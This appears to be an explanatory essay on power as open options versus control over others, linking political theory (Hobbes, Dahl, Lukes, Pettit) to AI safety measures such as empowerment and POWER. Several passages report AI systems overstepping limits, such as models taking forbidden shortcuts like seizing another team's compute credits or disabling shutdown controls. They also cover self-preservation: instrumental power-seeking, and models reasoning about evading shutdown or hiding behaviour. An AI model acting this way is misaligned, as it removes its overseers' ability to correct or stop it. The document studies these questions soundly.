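# Power as open options and power as control over others

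## The question and the ideas it rests on

Power, in the broadest sense, is the ability to bring things about. Political theorists, economists and AI researchers use the word both for having many possible futures within reach and for controlling what other people do. These two abilities often go together, but they need not. The difference now has practical importance in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A common argument in that field starts from the claim that a very capable AI system would try to widen its own options, and concludes that humanity would lose control of its future. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what power is, and on whether one party can gain it without another losing it.

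Who counts as powerful can depend on whether power means having many open options or having control over others. Two imaginary people show the difference. A hermit owns a spacecraft, with enough fuel and tools to go almost anywhere and build almost anything there. Nobody works for her or trades with her, and nothing she did would change anyone else's plans. A prison governor decides when several hundred people wake, what work they do and who may see a visitor. He can do very little outside the prison, because he has no savings and no free time. He couldn't spend next month by the sea if he wanted to.

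The hermit has a lot of *power-to*, the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they involve anyone else. The governor has *power-over*, the ability to determine or alter what someone else does, wants or can do. In ordinary speech, the hermit could count as powerful or not. People say that money is power, and a spacecraft is worth a lot of money. But a historian looking for the powerful figures of an age would pass over someone whom nobody ever obeyed, feared or needed.

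*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could ruin civilisation, includes an outcome in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. Each of them might live like the hermit, with more places to go and more things to make than anyone alive today. They would have more power than we do if power means personal options, but almost none if it requires influence over what others do, AI systems included. Engineers would have to choose between the same two definitions if they wrote the protection of human power into an AI system's goals, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes, because the system would protect whatever its measure of power counted and might give up the rest.

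### Hobbes's definition

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of power-to in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), where he defined a man's power as "his present means; to obtain some future apparent good". The good need only be apparent, so foolish aims count as well as wise ones. The means are present, so a person has the power now, even if he never uses it. The definition involves no other person. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011), the political scientist James Read calls it purely "power-to" and points out that it allows any means, including persuasion, purchase and violence.

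By this definition the hermit is powerful, but most of the powers Hobbes lists work through other people: servants, friends, popularity, eloquence, a reputation for prudence. Friends and servants count because they are "strengths united". Riches count when their owner is generous, since generosity brings friends and servants; without it, wealth only exposes the owner to envy. Hobbes even rates the sciences as small powers, because few people can recognise them in anyone. A rich recluse who can navigate between planets would therefore have few of the powers on his list. For Hobbes, the greatest human power is that of a commonwealth, which unites the powers of most men, by their consent, in one person.

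The list is consistent with the definition because Hobbes treats other people's obedience and goodwill as very effective means to what one wants, which makes power-over one kind of power-to. On this view, the governor's authority counts as power only to the extent that it helps him get what he wants, and ordering several hundred men to sew mailbags may not help him much.

Later theorists disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Hobbes on the power-to side and contrasts him with the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined power as getting one's way with other people. Some of the philosophers it surveys follow Hobbes in treating power-over as a special case of power-to. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the word has two meanings and that looking for one account of both is a mistake.

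### Agents, states and goals

AI researchers needed a more exact vocabulary for what an agent could do from its current situation, and they took it from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A three-by-three board, like the one Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used in a series of experiments in 2022, is enough to illustrate the terms.

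The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here a piece that stands on one square at a time. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. Only the piece's position matters on this board, so there are nine states, one for each square. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state: move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. One example is "Go right until you meet the wall, then up until you meet the corner, then stay." Even this small board allows 103,680 policies, because the agent has three choices in each corner, four in the middle of each side and five in the centre.

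A *reward function* represents a goal by giving every state a number. Suppose it gives 1 to the top-right square and 0 to all the others, and that early reward counts for more than late reward. An agent in the bottom-left corner needs four moves to reach its goal, while an agent in the centre needs two. Now suppose that the goal is not yet settled and any of the nine squares may turn out to have the reward. The average trip is then two moves from the corner and one and a third from the centre. An agent that will have some goal, but does not yet know which, does better to wait in the centre. The formal measure of power that Harris and Suo computed for each square is also higher for the centre than for the corner.

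An agent's *option set* is the set of outcomes it could bring about from its current position. On the nine-square board, the agent can eventually get from any square to any other, so the centre's advantage is speed. If a square had no way out, an agent that stepped onto it would have only one outcome left. Researchers often model the shutdown of an AI system as a square of this kind. The hermit's spacecraft is more like the centre of a very large board, and it is useful to her even before she has decided where to go.

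### Why a capable AI might seek options

On the small board, the centre is a good starting place for most goals. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that something similar holds in the world at large, where agents with very different final goals, the ones they pursue for their own sake, would find the same intermediate goals useful. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

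In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of achieving their goals, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Later writers usually quote this statement of the idea. His examples include staying in existence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People in modern societies don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for them.

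Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes keeping one's options open among the usual candidates, and observes that many of them, perhaps all, are forms of power-seeking. For instance, an agent that is still running has at least some power to pursue its goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) support part of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments where an agent can face shutdown, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

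Hobbes had noticed something similar in people. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, which the study guide SparkNotes excerpts, he attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power". He explained it by insecurity, since a person cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more. Hobbes's explanation depends on rivals, but Bostrom's applies even to an AI with no competitors, which could still use more matter and energy to run faster, build backups or check its work. If acquiring extra resources had no drawback, even a system whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to verify that there really were 32.

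Power comes up in arguments about AI danger because the pursuit of it seems to make harmless goals unsafe. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Humans may be threats, and their bodies are made of physical resources. More generally, options are useful for many goals, so a capable AI may try to gain them, and people may lose theirs in the process.

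The word "power" can change its meaning partway through this argument. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote one of its leading versions, says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is right about power-to, but his argument also depends on the premise that some AI systems will seek power over humans, which isn't true by definition. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from power-to to control of humanity. He also separates two claims in Bostrom's statement: that something would be useful to an agent, and that the agent will pursue it.

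Experiments on existing systems bear mostly on that smaller gap. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models seven kinds of workplace task. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions, such as taking computing credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that were about to shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it did not. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure and kept the shortcut forbidden, the count rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. The researchers saw no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users, so these results show models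 using a shortcut because it helped with an assigned task. They provide little evidence about what a system would do if it could act freely over a long period.

Training can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through reinforcement learning in which an automatic check of its answers supplied the reward. The study put the same 76 scenarios to successive versions of the model and counted the responses that contained worrying reasoning, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% after an earlier stage of training, reached 46% about 200 steps into the reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%. Another AI model scored the responses, and a second AI judge agreed with it on only 55% of them at the peak,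 so the fall is better established than the height of the peak. The fall still counts against the expectation that more optimisation steadily increases power-seeking.

### Two separate questions

The hermit and the governor raise the question of what counts as power, while the worry about AI raises the question of whether one agent's gain must be another's loss. The two questions are easy to confuse, and Hobbes gave different impressions on the second at different times. Read quotes an earlier work, *The Elements of Law*, in which Hobbes reasoned that because one man's power hinders another's, power is only the excess of one over the other, and equal powers cancel out. If so, nobody can gain power except at someone else's expense. The definition in *Leviathan* doesn't imply this. As Read says, whether a person gets some good at another's expense depends on what the good is and how he tries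 to get it. Hobbes introduces conflict later in *Leviathan*, through scarcity and the absence of trust and enforceable law.

Adding a second agent to the nine-square board illustrates the same point. If two agents may share a square, the first can move to the centre without hindering the second. If they may not, the second cannot reach the centre while the first is there, and its shortest route from the middle of one side to the middle of the opposite side grows from two moves to four. Its shortest routes between corners stay the same length. The first agent's move, its reason for moving and the definition of power are the same in both cases, so the different effect on the second agent comes only from the rule about sharing.

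Real resources come in both kinds. With the budget shortcut in the workplace experiment, every credit one team gained came from another team. Bostrom notes that competitors may already have secured all the cosmic resources within reach of an agent that starts late. A hermit who only flies around takes very little from anyone. If she claims every asteroid worth mining, she takes a lot from the people she shuts out, even though she has given them no orders and may not know they exist. She could also mine the asteroids and sell the metal cheaply, which might let other people build things they couldn't build before. If they came to depend on her for the metal, she would also gain some of the governor's power.

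## Measuring power by the futures an agent can reach

Power-to comes in degrees. A hermit with a spacecraft has more of it than a hermit with a bicycle. Researchers have tried to quantify it in three ways: counting the outcomes an agent can reach, measuring how far its actions determine what happens next, and averaging how well it could do across many possible goals.

A small example is enough to compare the three measures. An agent that is alone must choose between a room with three exits and a room with one. Each exit leads to a different place. The agent has to leave the room at the next step, and it then stays for good wherever it ends up. The room with three exits leaves more open, but how much more depends on the measure. In less clear cases, the choice of measure can change which room ranks first.

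### Counting outcomes

The simplest measure is the number of options, which is 3 for the first room and 1 for the second. Economists arrived at this measure by studying freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that ranking sets by their number of options is the only rule that satisfies three plausible conditions. The first is that all sets with a single option rank equally, because none of them offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them ranks higher.

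These conditions leave counting as the only way to rank sets of options. Suppose the possible places are a garden, a library, a harbour and a market. The garden alone ranks equally with the harbour alone, so when the library is added to both, garden-and-library ranks equally with harbour-and-library. By the same reasoning, harbour-and-library ranks equally with harbour-and-market. Garden-and-library therefore ranks equally with harbour-and-market, and any pair of places ranks equally with any other pair. A pair ranks above a single place, and adding a third place to both sides makes a trio rank above a pair.

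Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule "naive". Suppose the market becomes a second garden, almost identical to the first. Under the rule, two gardens then offer as much freedom as a garden and a harbour, which seems wrong. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ian Carter, in which a man can fire a gun with either hand and send the bullet along the same path. Carter would count the shared part of the two outcomes only once.

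This intuition is surprisingly hard to turn into a general rule. One natural proposal is to compare two options that could be added to a set by how much each differs from the most similar option already there, and to prefer the one that differs more. Cote reports that Martin van Hees proved no consistent ranking can follow this proposal in every case once there are four or more options.

Another way to deal with duplicates is to ask what the extra options are for. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. They never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it, and they may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that, under one further technical condition, such people choose as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the value of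 its best item under each taste.

For example, someone might want the garden if it is dry tomorrow and the library if it rains. If the right place is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, either place alone scores 1 and the two together score 2. A second, identical garden adds nothing, because it is never better than the first. Nehring (1999) later extended this approach to choices where the menu the person will get is uncertain.

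### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial life wanted a score that would work for any agent, from a bacterium to a person. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) based one on communication theory. They treated the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal received, and defined empowerment as the largest amount of information that the reading could carry about the actions. They decided against counting the available actions because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

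The formula is

Empowerment = the maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)] over all ways of choosing A

where A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is what its sensor reads afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone knows what the agent did. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is the *mutual information* between action and outcome, and it is zero if the actions make no difference.

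In the room with three exits, the doors are reliable, so knowing which door the agent took leaves no uncertainty about the destination. The formula then reduces to the largest possible uncertainty about the destination, which is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, reached when the agent picks each door equally often. With one exit, the destination is certain and empowerment is 0. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, proved that in any world with finitely many states and no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart, so it ranks rooms in the same order as counting those states does.

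The random choice of doors is a way of measuring what the agent could do. An agent that always walks to the garden still has 1.58 bits of empowerment. Taking the maximum also stops redundant actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent chose among them evenly, its actions would carry less than a tenth of a bit of information about the outcome. Its empowerment is one bit, because it has two possible outcomes and could choose the odd action half the time.

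### POWER

Neither counting nor empowerment involves goals. Turner and colleagues put them back in. Their measure, POWER, asks how well an agent would do from a given state if it pursued whatever goal it turned out to have, and averages the answer over many possible goals. Like Kreps's rule, it scores a set of options by the best one for each goal. The formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

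Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards by following the best policy for R. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

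The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being where it already is. The weights on future rewards add up to γ / (1 − γ), and the fraction at the front is the inverse of that sum, so multiplying by it converts the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without the fraction, even small rewards would add up to an enormous total for a patient agent, because the sum of the weights grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

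Suppose each place in the example has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the room with three exits, the agent goes to the place with the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step, so POWER is the average of the highest of three draws. The chance that all three fall below some number x is x³, which gives an average of 3/4. With one exit, POWER is 1/2, and with n exits it is n / (n + 1).

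| Exits | Outcomes counted | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

All three columns rise, but at very different rates. The hundredth exit adds as much to the count as the second did, but almost nothing to POWER, since an agent with 99 places to choose from can already find one it likes. An agent with one exit has no control, and its POWER of 0.5 in the first row is what it would get by luck alone. Its POWER is two thirds that of an agent with three exits, but this doesn't mean it has two thirds as much control.

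POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to reach the place behind the single exit, the one-exit room would have a POWER of 1 and the other room 0. Turner and colleagues deal with this by reassigning the rewards. In the example, if the reward moves to each of the four places in turn, the room with three exits has more POWER in three cases out of four. They proved more generally that if the options at one state include a copy of all the useful options at another, the first state has more POWER in at least as many reassignments as it has less, whatever the starting distribution. This result is about the number of possible goals, and the goals that people actually give to machines may be an unusual selection.

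### When the measures give different answers

Randomness is the easiest way to make the measures disagree. Suppose the three exits become unreliable, so that each leads to the intended place 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time. Compared with a room that has two reliable exits, this room scores higher by counting (3 against 2) and very slightly higher on POWER (0.675 against 0.667), but lower on empowerment (about 0.66 bits against 1). Its empowerment is lower because the agent's choice no longer determines where it will land. Its POWER is higher because a third place gives the agent a better chance of finding one it likes, and the wrong place may still be fairly good.

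If the exits became completely random, the count would still be 3, but empowerment would be 0 and POWER only 0.5. Counting therefore needs an extra rule for outcomes the agent can't be sure of. Cote describes one proposed rule, which ranks sets by the options an agent can expect to have left when it chooses.

Differences like these also appear in randomly generated environments. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with varying probabilities. They scored the states by empowerment and by a measure related to POWER, based on how likely a person would be to attain each outcome if they tried. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order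 and 0 no relation. The test favoured agreement between the measures, because every outcome was something the person might want.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle, because someone has to decide which differences matter for each measure. If two of the three exits lead to almost identical gardens, the count is 3 if the gardens are treated as separate outcomes and 2 if they are treated as one. For empowerment, the agent's sensor determines which differences matter. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result if the sensor reads only the page, but different results if the agent can also feel its hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explicitly includes the sensor in its formula and uses it to select the features of the future that the agent wants to control. For POWER, the reward distribution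 determines which differences matter. The room scores 0.75 if the two gardens have independent rewards, and 0.67 if their rewards are always equal.

A bad decision here can reverse the ranking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot might set up a room for a person who has three steps to act and one of four possible goals. In the first setup, the person can't reach any of the goals, but at each step can flip one of seven useless switches or leave them alone. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches don't work and the person can reach any of the goals. This gives only 13 possible histories, one for each goal at each of the three steps and one in which nothing happens, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first setup. For a patient agent, POWER would have much the same fault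 if every pattern of switches had its own independent reward. It avoids the fault only if whoever chooses the reward distribution already knows that nobody cares about the switches.

Which room gives an agent more options also depends on how far ahead it plans. The room with three exits offers three outcomes whether the agent looks one step ahead or two. Suppose a second room has a single exit into a hall, where the agent cannot stay, and the hall has ten exits of its own. That room offers one outcome at one step and ten at two. The first room's empowerment is therefore 1.58 bits at both horizons, while the second's rises from 0 to 3.32 bits. POWER has no fixed horizon, but the discount factor γ has a similar effect. The first room has a POWER of 0.75 for any γ, while the second rises from 0.5 towards 0.91 as the agent becomes more patient, and overtakes the first when γ is about 0.61. Harris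 and Suo found the same kind of shift in simulated mazes, where short-sighted agents had most POWER at any junction and far-sighted ones only near the centre.

Turner and colleagues consider it a defect that empowerment requires picking a number of steps. In one of their examples, an agent's empowerment alternates between two values as the number of steps goes from odd to even, and never settles. In another, two states have equal empowerment even though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate stop and final destination independently. The second problem applies to the original definition, which uses only the sensor reading at the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid it by measuring the whole path and letting the agent react along the way, but they still have to choose a number of steps.

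All three measures can also include options that the agent has no realistic way of finding. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their second version of POWER replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent can choose among an astronomical number of actions, which lead to five final places. Two of those places can each be reached by only one particular action. With the same even spread of rewards as before, the agent scores 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it has found the three easy places, and 0.83 if it learns to reach all five.

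The second version of POWER helps with a puzzle that a reader put to Harris. Every decision in a finite life closes off some possibilities, so babies should have more power than adults if power is measured by open options. Harris agreed with the reasoning. But a baby knows almost no policies, so it could easily score below its parents on this version.

### Other people as part of the environment

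None of these formulas represents other people separately from the rest of the agent's environment. Klyubin and colleagues divide the world into the part of the agent that senses, the part that acts, and everything else. POWER uses the probabilities of what happens next after each action. Other people enter both measures as walls and weather do, by changing what the agent's actions lead to. Even Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who model both a robot and a human, average over the robot's behaviour and treat the result as the human's environment.

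*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes an experiment with an agent on an endless grid. The agent can reach 61 squares in five moves, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A fixed box nearby blocks some of its paths and can lower this to 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can bring about around 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can push the box but not perceive it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits again. All these numbers would be the same if the box were a servant who always stepped where the agent pushed him.

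Suppose a guard in the room with one exit will unlock two more doors if the agent tells him to. The agent then has three outcomes, 1.58 bits and a POWER of 0.75, the same as if a button opened the doors. If the guard sometimes disobeys, the scores change as they would with a faulty lock. If he also salutes on command, the number of outcomes rises only if salutes are on the list of outcomes, and POWER rises only if some possible goal involves them.

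This makes the prison governor's score difficult to determine. If the sensor records the prisoners' jobs, and he assigns each of 300 prisoners to one of two jobs, he can bring about 2^300 arrangements, which is 300 bits of empowerment. A hermit who could fly to any of a million destinations would have about 20 bits. If the sensor records only where the governor himself goes, he has hardly any. The measure ignores the fact that the prisoners are people in both cases, and a man with 300 light switches would also have 300 bits.

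The prisoners' options don't appear in the governor's score either, so a single-agent measure cannot show whether they lose options when he gains them. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. To study this, researchers have to give the other agents their own goals and scores.

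## Power as control over other agents

A measure that gives 300 prisoners and 300 light switches the same score is little help in finding out who runs a city. Political scientists who asked that question defined power as a relation between people. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) says that one "cannot have power in a vacuum, but only in relation to someone else". These political scientists disagreed about what the relation is, and several of their definitions began with a case that an earlier definition had missed.

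### Getting one's way

Max Weber's definition came first. The website Who Rules America? quotes a translation in which power is the chance that people will realise their own will in a social action "even against the resistance of others". The prison governor clearly has this kind of power, because he wants everyone up at six and they get up, though most would rather sleep. The word "even" means that power can exist where nobody resists. If all the prisoners liked getting up early, the governor would still have power over them, as long as he would have got his way if they had wanted to stay in bed.

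Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". This definition shifted the focus from A's will to B's behaviour. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do so, but he can't take the credit, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn off at a junction does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on.

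To measure the amount of power, Dahl compared two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In his example, a student, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father's order to stay at home and mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming, the father has a perverse sort of power over him.

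As Read points out, Dahl's definition does not require B to act against his own preferences or interests. For example, a policeman who keeps drivers off a flooded road has power over them even though he is protecting them.

Dahl found no satisfactory way to combine different powers into a total. For example, he could get ten students to come to a Friday exam when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. To say who had more power, someone would have to decide how an exam compares with a parking space. Measures of open options have the same difficulty with near-duplicates.

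Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, objects that Dahl's verbal definition is circular, since "A can get B to do it" already means that A has the power to get B to do it. M is defined by comparing probabilities, without the word "can". But Parietti thinks that such conditions specify only when someone has power, and that we still need an account of what power is.

M is also hard to measure in practice. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by comparing their votes with the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, when any influence would have happened, so a "chameleon" who guessed what the majority would do and voted the same way would rank at the top. Bachrach and Baratz describe a similar problem, in which a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept may see them all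 become law without having any power over Congress.

### Agendas and wishes

Suppose the prison governor sets up a prisoners' committee and promises to do whatever it votes for. The committee votes on the menu and the paint colour, and he complies every time. Visiting hours never come up, because he writes the agenda. Someone who measured power by counting votes would conclude that the prisoners ran the prison. Bachrach and Baratz called controlling the agenda in this way *nondecision-making*, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

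Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the idea confuses issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda with issues that stay off it because existing habits and rules happen to work against them. If no prisoner has ever thought of asking the committee about visits, the silence is not evidence that the governor did anything. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to find out what happened when somebody tried to raise the subject.

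Bachrach and Baratz also used the word "power" more narrowly than Dahl. They held that A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives way because he fears losing something he values more than getting his way. They imagined a sentry who levels his gun at several men in turn and orders them to halt. A trained soldier stops because he believes in obeying sentries, not because of the gun, so the sentry has exercised no power. A saboteur runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him. The sentry has used force, which he needed only because his threat had failed. A third man, who wants to die, ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him, and the sentry does. Bachrach and Baratz thought this man had exercised power over the sentry, who fired because he feared dishonour and prison.

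In most of these examples, A and B want different things. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), argued that power can also prevent the disagreement by shaping what people want. If the governor persuaded the prisoners over the years that visits only upset their families, he would not need to threaten anyone or control the agenda. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) takes an example from Thomas Frank's book about Kansas. Republican campaigners often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers, though farm property made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed and the very rich gained far more than anyone else.

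It is hard to show that someone has this sort of power, because the people subject to it don't object. An observer has to judge what they would have wanted without it, and may substitute his own opinions for theirs. The prisoners might also have stopped wanting visits without any persuasion, as people often do with things they cannot have. Lukes's claim, like Dahl's, needs evidence that someone's actions made the difference, but Lukes has to show a change in what people want, which is harder to observe than a change in how they vote.

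### Incentives, luck and consent

In definitions quoted by Lukes and Haglund, the political theorist Keith Dowding distinguishes the two kinds of power. *Outcome power* is the ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, and *social power* is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure" of other people for the same purpose. If the governor mends the prison roof himself, he uses outcome power. If he promises an extra hour outdoors to anyone who mends it, he uses social power. Social power can be exercised through offers as well as threats, so it is broader than power as Bachrach and Baratz define it. Like Hobbes, Dowding treats control over others as one means to outcomes.

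The word "deliberately" separates social power from mere effect. Suppose the hermit's sales of asteroid metal force a mine on Earth to close. The miners now do things they wouldn't otherwise have done, and M would count this because Dahl defined M independently of A's intentions. But the hermit may never have heard of the miners, and she can't choose which of them retrains and which moves away. The governor can decide who works in the kitchen and who in the laundry, so he has far more control than she does, even though her effect on people's lives might be larger.

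Getting what you want is not enough for power either. Brian Barry, whom Lukes and Haglund also quote, defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you do try. A country whose wishes usually match those of a powerful neighbour might get its way 90% of the time if it does nothing and 92% if it lobbies, so its luck is 0.9 and its decisiveness only 0.02. Another might get its way 10% of the time if it does nothing and 60% if it lobbies. Its luck is only 0.1, but its decisiveness is 0.5, so its lobbying changes the outcome far more often.

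For Barry, power also depends on how much opposition a person can overcome. A committee chair with a casting vote decides the outcome only when the other members split evenly, but a prison governor can set the time for getting up even if every prisoner disagrees.

Dowding extended the idea to *systematic luck*, his term for how some groups, such as the owners of capital, regularly get what they want without acting because of how society is arranged. He warned against assuming that when one group is powerless, another must be holding it down. A large group may fail simply because it is hard to organise. Lukes and Haglund reply that an advantage isn't luck if unequal power keeps reproducing it. They say that powerful people often help to make organising difficult, for example when companies make it harder to form a union, and that investors limit what governments can do just by carrying on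 their normal business.

This dispute is partly about whether power has to be deliberate and partly factual. Dowding's test for the factual part is whether the investors can respond when someone challenges their interests. If they can, they had power even while they did nothing; otherwise they were only lucky.

People can also give someone the right to direct them. The University of Connecticut's *Overview of Power Concepts* defines authority as a position in which others have ceded their agency to someone who acts on their behalf. Bachrach and Baratz go further and call authority the opposite of power, because B obeys for reasons that B accepts. In their example, a policeman asks to come into your house, and you let him in because you assume he has a good reason. If you find out that he has none and still do as he says, he is relying on power. Your behaviour looks the same from outside in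 both cases, and M would also be the same if you always obey him and would never otherwise have opened the door.

### Power that is never used

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave is subject to his master's power even if the master is kindly, lets him choose his work and go where he likes, and never gives him an order. The master could take back these freedoms tomorrow, and no court would stop him. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being exposed to another's unchecked ability to interfere, even if the other never uses it.

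Unused power matters for Pettit because the slave's freedoms last only as long as the master's goodwill. They could end if the master lost his temper or a crueller heir inherited the estate. A sensible slave would therefore study his master's moods and try to please him, so the power could affect his life without the master doing anything. If a new law let the slave leave whenever he wished, he would no longer be at the master's mercy, even if neither man behaved differently afterwards.

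The case also shows that an option set depends on what we assume about other people. The slave has many options if the master will stay kind, but can count on very few if the master might do anything within his power.

Dahl's measure gives a similar result if it describes what would happen, not just what has been observed. If the master ordered the slave to stay at home, the slave would almost certainly stay, so M is close to 1. But an observer could live in the house for years without recording an order. M also doesn't account for checks on power. The traffic policeman may score just as high as the master, but he has to answer to a court if he directs drivers into danger.

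The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a master who is very unlikely to interfere reduces the slave's freedom very little. Pettit answers that interference may be improbable either because the master is kind or because the slave is protected, and only the protection would remain if the master changed his mind. Pettit seems right about who is in control, though Carter and Kramer may still be right about how much the slave can expect to do.

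### Influence that leaves options unchanged

AI researchers have measured influence between artificial agents with the same mathematics as empowerment. Natasha Jaques and colleagues did so in 2019, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents in simulated games an extra reward for actions that changed what the other agents did next. The influence of an action a on another agent's choice b, in a given situation, is

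Influence(a) = the sum over every b of P(b | a) × log2[P(b | a) / P(b)]

where P(b | a) is the probability of b after action a, and P(b) is its average probability over all the actions A might have taken instead. If B would behave in the same way whatever A did, the two probabilities are equal, every logarithm is zero, and so is the influence. Averaged over A's actions, this quantity is the mutual information between what A does and what B does.

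For example, suppose Jones's professor tosses a coin to decide whether to threaten him. Jones then reads the book half the time overall, but 99% of the time after a threat. This gives 0.92 bits of influence, close to the maximum of one bit for a choice between two options. Suppose another student admires the professor so much that a recommendation alone raises her chance of reading the book from 1% to 99%. The influence is again 0.92 bits. But after the threat Jones can no longer skip the book and pass the course, whereas the other student can still do everything she could before.

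The professor could also remove every copy of the book from the shops and libraries. This would take an option away from Jones altogether but hardly change what he does, because he probably wasn't going to read it.

| What the professor does | M | Average influence (bits) | Option the student loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to fail Jones | 0.98 | 0.92 | Skipping the book and passing |
| Recommends the book to an admirer | 0.98 | 0.92 | None |
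| Removes every copy before Jones can read it | −0.01 | 0.005 | Reading the book |

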